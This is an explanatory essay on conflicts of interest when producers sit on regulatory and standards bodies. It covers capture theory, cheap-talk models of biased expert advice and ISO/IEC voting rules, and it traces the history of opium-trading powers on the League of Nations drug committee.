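# Conflicts of interest when producers of a regulated good sit on its oversight bodies

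## What is a conflict of interest on an oversight body?

Oversight bodies are the committees, boards, panels and agencies that advise on, set, apply or enforce the rules for a regulated good. Many include producers, meaning firms or governments that earn money from making, selling or taxing that good. In 1971, for instance, a vice president of the boiler-parts maker McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of a subcommittee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' safety code. The subcommittee's work covered cutoffs that stop a boiler's fuel when its water runs low, and McDonnell & Miller was the leading American maker of them. After a new entrant, Hydrolevel, won a major customer from the firm, the vice president helped plan a letter of enquiry to the subcommittee. The firm's sales staff used the reply to tell buyers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. The Supreme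 Court held the society liable in 1982. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), a case study from the American Society of Civil Engineers, presents the affair as an example of what can happen when committee members neglect their responsibilities.

The vice-chairman had a conflict of interest from the day he took the seat, before anyone drafted a letter. The term has a fairly settled meaning, which comes mostly from medicine. *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), a report by the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a judgement about a primary one. The report drew on the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who in 1993 had described conditions under which professional judgement "tends to be" unduly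 influenced, but it replaced the tendency with a risk. Under the 2009 definition, it is enough to show that a person's situation makes undue influence more likely, even if most people in that situation would judge properly.

An oversight body's primary interest is whatever it exists to protect, such as the safety of people near boilers. The secondary interest is usually money, though the Institute of Medicine also includes professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Rules focus on money because outsiders can measure it more easily than ambition. Wanting to sell boiler parts is legitimate, but it becomes objectionable when a member gives sales more weight than safety in deciding which parts are safe.

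People who learn that they have a conflict often hear an accusation and reply that they would never let money sway them. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the framework chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, treats this reply as irrelevant because outsiders cannot reliably discover a member's motives, and a serious attempt to do so would intrude on the member's privacy. Judging the decision instead of the person is also difficult. Few of the people whom a decision affects can assess it, those who can may manage it only after the damage is done, and many decisions are close calls for which a member could give respectable reasons either way. Officials may also deceive themselves about their own motives, according to Thompson and his Harvard colleague Archon Fung, whose argument is reported in the Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*.

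### Bias, corruption and capture

Bias is an actual distortion of judgement. A chemist who owns shares in a pesticide maker has a conflict of interest but may still interpret the toxicity data impartially, while a chemist with no shares may be biased by temperament or habit. The shares are still a concern because people seem to be poor at noticing their own bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes experiments in which affiliation with an interested party shifted people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said. The experiments don't establish how large the effect would be on a real board, whose members may have decades of experience in the field, but they do suggest that a member's sincerity is weak evidence of impartiality.

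Corruption requires an act, such as taking a bribe or knowingly trading a decision for gain. The National Academies' chapter distinguishes it from a conflict of interest because the two call for quite different procedures. Conflict-of-interest rules address situations in order to prevent harm, whereas a kickback is an offence. The chapter also rejects the common contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, because that contrast suggests that no real conflict exists until somebody has behaved badly.

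Regulatory capture, which operates on a larger scale than any of these, is the lasting diversion of regulation from the public interest towards the interest of the regulated industry. In the best-known version of the idea, the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy with votes and money. Industries want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, curbs on substitutes (or help for complementary goods), and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more to them than a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter the industry and share the subsidy. Stigler's example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a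 single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters rarely stop such bargains, because each voter loses little and so has little reason to study them.

Stigler had limited evidence for his thesis. His main test used the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most directly with trains, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. His three explanatory variables (farm trucks, length of rail haul and road quality) accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that safety could also explain the pattern. Thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger,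 so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set much the same limits. They add that Stigler's thesis was hard to reconcile with the sweeping American deregulation of airlines, trucking and telecommunications that began within a few years of his article.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, turned this kind of doubt into a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture, they argue, ought to do three things:

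- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Carpenter and Moss illustrate the gap between suspicion and proof with an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss note that it proves only that one interested observer expected them to.

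By this standard, a producer's seat supplies a motive and an opportunity for capture but is not evidence of it. Even the boiler affair would probably not qualify. The intent and action are clear, but Carpenter and Moss require that an industry divert regulation "consistently or repeatedly", and Hydrolevel's complaint concerned one interpretation of one code. Capture can also occur without a seat, through campaign money, threats of litigation or the prospect of a later job in the industry.

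Carpenter and Moss admit that the strict standard may miss real cases. When an industry gets its way because officials have come to share its outlook, there will be few documents that prove intent. The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed, which at least provides a fixed reference point. This often works for safety bodies, because the founding law or treaty usually specifies the harm to prevent.

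Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rules, or with new rules and a new agency. Industry may also push for either more regulation or less. Stigler had in mind industries that obtain rules to keep rivals out, as McDonnell & Miller tried to do with Hydrolevel. Carpenter and Moss think the more pressing form in recent decades has been "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced.

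### How a producer's interest reaches a seat

The most visible source of conflict is employment. A company's engineer or lawyer joins the committee while still paid by the company, so their career depends on an employer with a direct stake in the committee's decisions.

A government can have the same interest. Where a state taxes the good, runs a monopoly in it or exports it, the state's delegate represents the treasury's stake, as the delegates of opium-trading powers did on the League of Nations' opium committee. Such a delegate may have no personal money in the trade, and so nothing to report on a form that covers only shares and consulting fees. The medical definition also fits this case a little awkwardly, because a finance ministry may regard revenue as a public duty. The delegate's position then partly resembles what the National Academies' chapter calls a conflict of obligation, a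 clash between two duties that each have a fair claim to come first. For a body that exists to restrict the good, though, revenue is still a secondary interest.

Other members are tied experts, who do not work for a producer but have income, shares, grants or other support from one. They are common in medicine. The Institute of Medicine found that industry funds most biomedical research in the United States, and that many academics consult for companies and some sit on company boards. According to the National Academies, a payment matters more when it is large relative to usual earnings in that profession, when the relationship is long and close, and when the money goes to the individual rather than to a university that supervises it. A seat on a company's scientific advisory board is therefore a more serious tie than a fee for one talk.

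Finally, a conflict can arise from the body's own funding. The Institute of Medicine describes professional societies that write treatment guidelines and chose not to disclose their industry funding. Every member of such a society could be free of personal ties to producers while the organisation itself depends on the producers' goodwill. Recusal, a member's withdrawal from a discussion or vote because of a conflict, does not solve this problem, since the organisation still receives the funding.

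Some oversight bodies reserve seats for industry representatives, who sit as open advocates. Whether these members have a conflict of interest depends on what the seat lets them do. A member who only presents the industry's case to the others is acting as a witness. If that member also votes on the outcome, the public is relying on their judgement about safety, so they have a conflict of interest under the ordinary definition, even if their tie to the industry is open.

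### Why the same tie matters more on some bodies

In the National Academies' chapter, the severity of a conflict depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the scope of the relationship and the person's discretion. The possible harm depends on the importance of the primary interest, the reach of the decision and how accountable the decision-maker is. The chapter was written with doctors and researchers in mind, but on an oversight body, the body's legal powers largely determine discretion, reach and accountability.

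An agency can reject an advisory panel's advice, which makes conflicts of interest on the panel seem the least serious kind. But this safeguard only works if the agency knows enough to disagree. If it doesn't, the panel effectively makes the decision, without the scrutiny that a formal ruling would attract.

Standards committees are groups, usually within private organisations, that write technical requirements which laws or contracts may then adopt. Their members have broad discretion over details that few outsiders read but that can have far-reaching effects. The mechanical engineers' codes were only advisory, yet most American states had written codes of this kind into their laws. Similarly, according to the National Academies' chapter, a clinical guideline that sets standards of care and criteria for insurance cover may affect millions of patients.

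A body that votes on binding rules has more formal power, but it generally acts in the open, and each member has only one vote among many, so a member's influence depends heavily on the voting rules. An enforcement decision has a small reach because it concerns one firm or product, but the member may be judging an employer or a competitor. Leniency is especially hard to correct, because the firm that benefits won't complain and nobody else may hear of it. In the Hydrolevel case, the boiler subcommittee hurt a rival by interpreting an existing rule, without writing a new one.

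### The case for producer seats and the case against

Defenders of producer seats argue first that producers have knowledge that oversight bodies need. Producers know how the good behaves, what it costs to change and where it fails, and much of this is unpublished. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, a sceptical article on technology regulation, argues that agencies cannot gather the detailed, fast-changing information that good rules need, and cites lack of expertise as one reason they turn to industry experts. The National Academies' chapter allows a similar exception in medicine, where a hospital might let the scientist who holds a patent help design an early trial because the treatment may not be safe without that person. Defenders also argue that producers can warn a committee that a rule is impracticable before it becomes law, and that firms may be more willing to obey a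 rule they helped to write.

The need for producers' knowledge is a good reason to hear and question them, and perhaps to oblige them to hand over data, but it isn't obviously a reason to give them a vote. To justify a vote, a defender has to show that the body needs producers' judgement when it makes a decision, or that firms will comply only with rules they have voted on. Both are empirical claims, and whether they are true could vary by industry.

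Critics answer that this knowledge is biased. The Institute of Medicine reports that articles on company-sponsored drug trials are more likely than others to favour the company's product, and that company-sponsored reviews of evidence tend to reach favourable conclusions even when their findings are not favourable. It cautions that companies may pay for the trials they expect to succeed, which could explain the trial results. This explains the reviews much less well, because their conclusions don't match their own findings.

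Delay is a simpler worry. A producer that sells under the existing rules earns money each year they last, so it can profit from requesting one more study even if it expects the rules to change eventually. But some requests for more study are justified, and outsiders judging a committee's record cannot tell which ones until the results come in.

The last objection is about trust. Even if producers behave impeccably, people may refuse to accept a sound decision from a body whose members stood to gain from it. Dickinson goes further and expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, which is one reason he prefers general law to new regulation. Carpenter and Moss would reject that preference, since a weakly captured regulator still leaves the public better off than no regulator. It is hard to judge from medicine alone how much weight these arguments deserve. The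 Institute of Medicine acknowledged that many questions about conflicts of interest had not been studied systematically, and that most of the studies it did have were observational.

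## How can a few producer seats change a committee's decision?

Producers who hold three seats on a committee of 24 will lose a vote if all the other members oppose them. They can still change the outcome by writing the text the committee votes on, supplying the facts it relies on, or blocking a proposal that most members support.

### Control of the agenda and the first draft

A producer that writes a committee's draft rule can get most of what it wants, even if the committee disagrees with it, when the committee can only accept or reject the draft. Suppose a committee is setting the first exposure limit for a chemical, on a scale from 0 (the strictest) to 1 (in effect, no limit). If it rejects the draft, the outcome stays at 1. The member with the deciding vote thinks 0.5 would be right, but will accept a draft of 0.9 because it is closer to 0.5 than 1 is.

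This depends on members being unable to amend the draft. If they can, somebody will propose 0.5 and win. But amending a long technical text takes work. A member has to notice what is missing, write an alternative and defend it with data, and a volunteer may have much less time for this than a company's standards staff. The definitions and the test method are especially easy to overlook, and a definition that leaves out a product exempts it from every requirement that follows.

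Committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, give their officers a good deal of power over drafts and agendas. Under the current rules, *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (2026), whoever proposes a new standard must supply at least an outline, should try to supply a first working draft, and nominates the project leader. One national body runs the committee's secretariat, which sets meeting agendas, prepares drafts and proposes responses to comments. When the secretariat proposes to circulate a revised draft or put it to a formal vote, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting only if two or more members object within eight weeks.

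The rules also restrain these officers. The chair has no vote, and the chair, secretariat and project leader must all act in a "purely international capacity". That duty concerns national loyalty, so a project leader who works for a producer could fulfil it and still favour the producer's design. Separate codes of conduct also apply. Members can comment on successive drafts, and the committee must respond to every comment, but in the final ballot they can only vote for the text, vote against it or abstain, and they may not make a vote in favour conditional on a change. A rejected text goes back to the committee, so the choice is less stark than in the exposure limit example.

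### Advice from a biased expert

A producer often knows things about its product that the rest of the committee doesn't. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of this situation, in which a well-informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such advice "cheap talk" because the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver cannot check it.

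Suppose the right exposure limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the producer knows it. The committee wants the right limit, while the producer wants one that is laxer by a known amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen limit and the one it wants, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1.

Suppose b = 0.1, so a producer that knows the right limit is 0.3 wants 0.4. If the committee believed any figure it heard, the producer would report 0.4 and get it. The committee can foresee this and subtract 0.1, but then the producer would add more, so precise reports are useless to the committee.

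Vague reports can still be credible. Let the producer say only whether the right limit is below or above some cutoff x. If it says "below", the committee's best choice is the middle of the lower range, x/2. If it says "above", the best choice is the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. For the producer to be truthful on both sides of the cutoff, it must be indifferent between these two choices when the right limit is exactly x. Its preferred limit at that point, x + b, must then lie halfway between them:

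x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = x/2 + ¼

This gives x = ½ − 2b, which is 0.3 when b is 0.1. The committee sets a limit of 0.15 after one message and 0.65 after the other. A producer that knows the right limit is 0.2 would like 0.3. It tells the truth because that leads to a limit of 0.15, which is closer to 0.3 than the 0.65 it would get by lying.

The producer cannot credibly send a third message. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes (Wolitzky, 2024), derives the general condition that each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three ranges would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 wide. As b grows, the cutoff falls, and once b reaches 0.25 the cutoff is zero and the producer can convey nothing credible.

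When the committee knows only that the limit lies in a range of width w, its expected squared error is w²/12. Weighting the two ranges by their probabilities gives (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no advice, the committee would choose 0.5 and its error would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so the biased advice removes nearly two-thirds of the expected squared error.

In this model, the committee knows the producer's bias and allows for it, so its limits are right on average, but they are less precise than they would be if it knew what the producer knows. The committee can narrow the right limit to a range of 0.3 when the producer concedes that a strict limit is necessary, but only to a range of 0.7 when the producer says a lax one would do. This imprecision hurts the producer too, and it would be better off if it could prove what it knows.

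The model also implies, against critics of producer seats, that the committee would make smaller errors if it let the producer set the limit. Every limit would then be 0.1 too lax, for a squared error of 0.01, which is a third of the error when the committee listens to the producer and then decides for itself. But the model treats a limit that is too lax as no worse than one that is equally too strict, and a body that exists to prevent injuries would probably not accept that assumption.

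The model also allows for a worse outcome, in which the committee ignores the producer and the producer has no reason to say anything useful. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for focusing on the most informative outcome. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that advice takes the form of ranges, but the theorem still holds.

### Consulting a second expert

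One remedy is to consult a second expert whose bias is opposed to the first's. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, extended the model to two experts who speak in turn, so that the second hears the first. They showed that the committee gains from consulting both experts if their biases are opposed, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

Krishna and Morgan's 1999 draft has an example in which two experts are biased in the same direction, one mildly (b = 1/40) and one more strongly (b = 1/9). If the committee consults only the mild expert, the expected squared error is 0.0083. If both experts' messages affect the decision, the error is at least 0.0247, so the committee should ignore the more biased expert. It might instead try taking the stricter of the two figures. Neither expert could then gain by exaggerating if each trusted the other to be truthful. But if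 the first expert exaggerates slightly, the second also prefers the exaggerated figure and repeats it. Sealed reports would prevent the second expert from following the first, though firms in the same trade association could agree on a figure beforehand.

The producer from the earlier example (b = 0.1) might sit with a health expert who knows the same facts but wants a stricter limit than the right one. The health expert proposes a limit first. The committee adopts it unless the producer objects and proposes one that is laxer by at least 2b, or 0.2, in which case it adopts the producer's. If the right limit is 0.5, the producer wants 0.6. When the health expert says 0.5, the producer has no reason to object, because the strictest limit it could propose is 0.7, which is just as far from 0.6. When the health expert says 0.45, the producer objects and gets 0.65. That is laxer than the limit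 the health expert would have got by telling the truth, so the health expert has a reason to be honest.

This works whenever the right limit is below 1 − 2b, which is 0.8 here. Above that, the scale has no room for the producer's objection, and the committee learns only that the limit is between 0.8 and 1. Even so, its expected squared error falls from 0.031 to about 0.0007. Opposed experts are useless if both are extremists, which here means a bias of at least half the scale. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan add that a chance for rebuttal can lead the experts to reveal the whole truth.

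The result holds only if both experts know the same facts. If the relevant toxicity tests are in a company's files, a health expert who hasn't seen them can't tell when the company is exaggerating. A seat for a consumer group may therefore do little unless it comes with access to the data. A firm that sells a substitute could be a more effective opponent, because it may understand the chemistry and would gain from a strict limit. Adding a second or third maker of the same chemical wouldn't help.

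### What the models leave out

These models assume that the committee knows how biased its advisers are, but a real committee usually has to guess. It might learn that a member owns shares in a producer, but not how much those shares affect the member's advice.

The models also leave out independent testing. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with older models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A committee that can repeat a producer's tests, or demand the raw results, is closer to the situation in those older models. If it also knows that a test was run, it can treat silence about the result as bad news, which gives the producer a reason to publish anything better than the worst result. Independent testing is therefore likely to help most where the committee knows which studies exist.

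Reputation and repeated dealings could make advice better or worse. A company that expects to advise the same committee for 20 years has a reason not to be caught exaggerating. But it could also earn trust by being accurate on small questions, then use that trust to mislead the committee on a large one. Wanting to appear competent doesn't guarantee honesty either. Krishna and Morgan's draft describes work by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which experts who speak in turn and care only about seeming accurate may ignore their own information and follow earlier speakers.

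Finally, the exposure limit is a single number, but many committee questions can't be answered with one. Wolitzky presents an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and doesn't mind which one the buyer takes, so it can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a producer might give honest advice about which of its two products is more dangerous if it earns the same from both. Wolitzky doubts that such honesty is robust, because even a slight preference between the goods could determine what the seller says.

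### The power to block

A group too small to pass a proposal may still be able to block one. The smallest number of votes needed to block a proposal is called the blocking minority, and it depends on the voting rule. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

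If 24 participating members vote and nobody else does, the two-thirds test requires 16 votes in favour, and the one-quarter test allows six against. Seven members can therefore defeat a draft that the other 17 support.

| Rule, with 24 votes cast | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 13 | 12 |
| Two-thirds majority | 16 | 9 |
| ISO/IEC rule for draft standards | 18 | 7 |
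| Unanimity | 24 | 1 |

The blocking minority shrinks when members abstain. If eight of the 24 abstain, only 16 votes count, and five negative votes are enough to block a draft. The rules encourage national bodies to abstain when they have no national consensus, so a company can give other countries' negative votes more weight just by dividing opinion in one country. National bodies that took no part in the committee's work may also vote on draft standards. Their votes count towards the one-quarter test but not the two-thirds test. Even if all 24 participating members voted in favour, nine negative votes from these other bodies could defeat the draft, since nine is more than a quarter of the 33 votes cast.

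These votes belong to countries, so a company has to work through national bodies, although a large company may have staff in several delegations. Producers rarely need to supply every vote needed to block a draft. If five members already oppose it for unrelated reasons, two more votes will defeat it. Where membership is open, producers can recruit extra voters, as steel-conduit makers did in the US case Allied Tube.

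Blocking a decision leaves the default rule in place. This helps producers if their good is already on sale without restrictions, but not if the law bans it until a committee approves it. A low blocking threshold can also protect the public, because seven health-minded members could stop a standard that producers had written for themselves. Under a simple majority, which ISO and IEC committees use for most routine decisions, those seven members would be outvoted.

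A consensus rule can give even one member some power. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Sustained opposition is not a veto, and the committee's leaders decide whether consensus exists. But they must first try in good faith to resolve the objection, and the objector can appeal. Another round of drafting can take about 24 weeks, with up to 12 weeks to circulate a new draft, at least eight for comments and up to four to compile them. On a body that cannot fall back on a vote, one member who keeps objecting may in effect have a veto.

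ISO (2026) told its members in a May letter that, under rules taking effect in October, it will automatically cancel projects that don't reach approval within 36 months, though international standards may get one extension of up to 12 months. The deadline should discourage open-ended delay, but an opponent who can hold up a project until then no longer needs seven votes to defeat it.

### Bias without intent

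Producers' representatives may do much of this without intending to mislead. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, argue that self-interest and concern for others work through different mental processes. Self-interest is automatic and often unconscious, while understanding a professional duty usually takes more thought. People therefore find it hard to see how self-interest affects their judgement, and even harder to remove the effect. The experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which people believed their own slanted assessments, fit this account.

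An engineer who drafts a standard may choose her employer's test method because it is the one she knows and trusts. A company toxicologist may ask for another study because he sincerely finds the evidence against the product weak. Neither is lying, so penalties for lying won't deter them.

Sincere bias has different effects from the strategic bias in Crawford and Sobel's model. Suppose a company scientist honestly believes the limit should be 0.4 when the right figure is 0.3, and makes the same error on every question. A committee that knew the size of the error could subtract 0.1 and recover the right limit exactly, which it could never do with a strategic adviser. But the scientist doesn't know about the error, so cannot warn the committee. If the other members take the scientist's sincerity as a sign of accuracy, they will set every limit 0.1 too lax.

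## What happened when opium-trading powers sat on the League of Nations drug committee?

Twelve countries met at The Hague in December 1911 to draft the first international drug treaty, and several had a trade to protect. Britain ruled India, which exported opium, and Germany dominated the manufactured-drug industry. The United States, which had pressed for the conference, had never grown much opium or coca. Sinha points out in *The History and Development of the Leading International Drug Control Conventions* (2001) that the United States could leave limiting those crops to other countries.

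Britain insisted that the conference also cover morphine, heroin and cocaine. Sinha reads this as an attempt to divert attention from Indian opium and to put German drug firms under the same rules as British ones. Germany got the chapter on manufactured drugs weakened so that governments only had to use their "best endeavours" to apply its controls. It also feared that its cocaine industry would suffer if only some countries applied the treaty. According to *Drugs, alcohol, and the First World War* (2014), an article in The Lancet, Germany therefore insisted that all 34 powers ratify the convention before it took effect.

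Any one of 34 governments could delay the opium convention's controls by doing nothing, which amounted to a unanimity rule. China, the Netherlands and the United States put the convention into force among themselves in 1915. Germany and most other countries joined only through the treaties that ended the First World War, under which ratifying the peace also counted as ratifying the convention.

Germany's fear had some basis. *Participation of the Health Committee of the League of Nations* (Knaffl-Lenz, 1952) reports that in the late 1920s, two countries outside the next drug treaty made large quantities of morphine compounds solely for smugglers. So a partial treaty could move the trade without shrinking it. But the condition suited German manufacturers whether or not the fear was sincere, because they could sell under the old rules until the last government signed.

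### Who sat on the Opium Advisory Committee

The League of Nations took over supervision of the Hague convention in 1920. That December its Assembly created the Advisory Committee on Traffic in Opium and Other Dangerous Drugs, usually called the Opium Advisory Committee, with seats for the "countries chiefly concerned". Eight governments attended from 1921. The table of their interests draws mainly on *The Opium Conferences* (1925), a survey by Quincy Wright, an American international law scholar.

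| Founding member | Interest in the trade |
|---|---|
| Britain | Opium monopolies in its Far Eastern colonies; drug manufacturers |
| India (under British rule) | Opium for eating at home and for export |
| France | Opium monopoly in its Far Eastern colonies |
| Netherlands | Opium monopoly in its Far Eastern colonies; coca growing in Java |
| Portugal | Opium monopoly in its Far Eastern colonies |
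| Japan | Opium monopoly in Formosa; makers of morphine, heroin and cocaine |
| Siam | Opium monopoly |
| China | Smoking banned, but military governors in many provinces lived on opium revenue |

A state monopoly could reduce consumption. In Burma and Formosa, British and Japanese officials sold opium only to licensed addicts, and smoking fell a great deal. The other monopolies had achieved little. Quincy Wright thought many governments had not tried very hard, because they valued the revenue and feared unrest among Chinese labourers if the supply stopped.

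Opium revenue could be large. League investigators found in 1926 that opium supplied 8 per cent of Persia's tax revenue and 16 per cent of its exports by value (May, *The Evolution of the International Control of Narcotic Drugs*, 1950). Persia was not one of the committee's founding members, but its reliance on opium shows why a finance ministry might resist a health measure. The committee's delegates were mostly diplomats or officials who ran drug controls at home, and they had no obvious personal stake in the trade.

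More drug-manufacturing countries gained seats as the committee grew. Germany and Yugoslavia joined in 1921, and Switzerland and Bolivia in 1924. A legal history, *The Organizational and Functional Framework as Devised by the League of Nations*, lists Germany, Japan and Switzerland as the chief makers of morphine, heroin and cocaine at the time, so by 1924 all three had seats. Countries that only consumed drugs had little voice for most of the decade. In 1929 the Assembly asked for more members without drug factories, and the League's Council then expanded the committee from 14 governments to 21.

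Three outside experts, called assessors, sat with the delegates. They could speak but not vote, and the League paid only their travel and daily expenses. John Jordan, a British diplomat, had helped negotiate the 1907 agreement under which Britain cut India's opium exports to China. Henri Brenier had been an administrator in French Indochina. Elizabeth Wright was the widow of Hamilton Wright, who had led the American delegation at The Hague, and she carried on his campaign. The assessors knew the trade well, but two of the three had spent their careers working for colonial powers.

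Sinha blames the weak enforcement of the Hague convention on an "Opium Control Board" whose member countries profited most from the drug trade. No such board appears in United Nations accounts from 1950, so Sinha may be describing the League's drug committee.

### Decisions in the committee's early years

In 1923 the United States, which attended as an observer, asked the committee to accept that any use of opium outside medicine and science was an abuse, and that growers should therefore produce no surplus. The committee agreed, but Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal and Siam added a reservation that treated opium for smoking as legitimate while a government was gradually suppressing the habit under the Hague convention. India added its own reservation for the custom of eating raw opium. Of the ten member governments, only China and Yugoslavia attached no reservation.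 Quincy Wright judged that the reservations "took all of the meaning out of the American proposal", because each consuming government would decide for itself what was legitimate.

The same year, the Opium Advisory Committee's representatives on a joint sub-committee with two members of the League's Health Committee stopped a discussion of heroin. The sub-committee's expert, the Austrian pharmacologist Erich Knaffl-Lenz, estimated from hospital and health-insurance records that medicine and science needed about 450 milligrams of opium per person a year, and that world production was at least ten times too high. The Opium Advisory Committee's own figure was 600 to 900 milligrams, which would have justified up to twice as much production. The Health Committee refused to accept that figure.

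Knaffl-Lenz also proposed a ban on making heroin, since most doctors thought other drugs could replace it. The health members agreed with him. The Opium Advisory Committee's representatives answered that nobody had asked the sub-committee to discuss heroin and that it had no power to do so. The sub-committee never met again. At the League's next drug conference, delegates declined to discuss world requirements because they thought the Health Committee's figures were not well enough founded.

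This is the agenda power described earlier for standards committees, and the two representatives could use it without winning an argument about medicine. But the account comes from the man whose proposal failed, and he published it almost 30 years later. The objection about powers may have been sincere, and the Health Committee's estimates were based on a handful of European countries.

### The Geneva conferences of 1924–25

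In June 1923, Britain suggested that the League hold two conferences, one on opium smoking in the Far East and the other on raw materials, manufactured drugs and trade. Historians disagree about why. McAllister (2011), in *Conflicts of Interest in the International Drug Control System*, lists three explanations: the issues really were separate, the officials in charge were incompetent, or the industrialised states of Western Europe wanted to tighten controls on East Asia while avoiding substantive controls on themselves. McAllister finds the last explanation the most convincing.

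The interested powers also strongly influenced the drafts. A six-member preparatory committee consisted of a British, a French and a Dutch official, an American, and the assessors Jordan and Brenier. It failed to agree, so the conferences worked from a draft by the Opium Advisory Committee. The *Organizational and Functional Framework* gives much of the credit for the compromise text to the delegates of India, an opium exporter, and Germany, a drug manufacturer.

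The first conference opened in November 1924 with the same eight governments that had founded the committee. They agreed that opium for smoking should be a government monopoly, which would at least end private profit from it, and they banned sales to minors. The United States had no seat there because it had already prohibited opium smoking at home and in the Philippines. Instead, it proposed at the second conference that the supply of smoking opium be cut by 10 per cent a year until it reached zero.

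Viscount Cecil replied for Britain that China was producing and smuggling so much opium that a ban in British colonies would only enrich smugglers. The colonial powers offered to end opium smoking within 15 years, but that period would start only when a League commission found that smuggling was under control. Stephen Porter, the head of the American delegation, said this was like waiting for burglary and homicide to cease. The American and Chinese delegations walked out on 6 February 1925.

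Cecil had a point about smuggling, since even the United States could not enforce its ban in the Philippines. But under the timetable, delay would harm only smokers. The colonial governments would keep their opium revenue for as long as smuggling continued, so they had little financial reason to want the commission to report success.

Forty-one states took part in the second conference, and the opium growers among them refused to limit raw opium to medical needs. On 10 February, after the walkouts, the conference accepted the American principle but allowed any country to make reservations. A French delegate then pointed out that allowing reservations defeated the principle, and two days later the conference withdrew its acceptance.

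Other governments contributed to these failures. Quincy Wright also blames the American delegation, which misunderstood how the League had divided the agenda and whose instructions were so rigid that it could barely negotiate. China refused to discuss practical ways of enforcing its own opium laws. The Soviet government stayed away, partly because it suspected the other powers of "seeking to promote their commercial interests", although Russia was itself a major grower.

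The second conference produced a stronger treaty than the Hague convention. It limited the manufacture of narcotics to medical and scientific purposes and required an import certificate from the buyer's government before any shipment could leave. These rules applied to European drug firms, which fits poorly with McAllister's explanation of the split. But the treaty set no limit on how much a country could manufacture.

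### The 1931 limits on manufacture

Overproduction continued. McAllister, quoted by Sinha, describes how colonial governments kept profiting from opium smoking while unscrupulous manufacturers moved to countries that had not ratified the 1925 treaty. In 1931 the League called another conference in Geneva, this time to limit how much factories could make.

The original draft gave each manufacturing country a quota, but the conference dropped the quotas after strong resistance. The public may have lost nothing by this, because quotas would have shielded existing manufacturers from new rivals, which Stigler thought industries usually want from regulation. The final convention required every country to estimate its medical and scientific needs each year, and used those estimates to cap what the country could make or import.

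When heroin came up again, Austria, at Knaffl-Lenz's prompting, proposed cutting its manufacture and asked a panel of experts from Germany, France, Britain and Austria whether medicine needed the drug. The panel found that heroin was extremely harmful and that less dangerous drugs could replace it. France and Britain objected that a ban would be inhuman to chronic invalids and that governments should first consult their own medical bodies. The British expert, Walter Dixon of Cambridge, rebutted these objections, although his own government had raised them.

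The Austrian proposal failed on a tied vote. A weaker measure to restrict heroin exports then passed by 10 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. Knaffl-Lenz blames the drug-producing countries, and the voting fits that account, but a few governments may have voted as they did because their doctors were cautious. In his view, the export rule did nothing to prevent heroin abuse.

The conference avoided the mistake of 1912 by requiring only 25 ratifications for the new convention, including some from the main manufacturing countries, so no single producer could delay it. The convention came into force within two years. Its limits also affected countries that never joined, because members could not export drugs to them beyond their estimated needs.

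### Boards without government delegates

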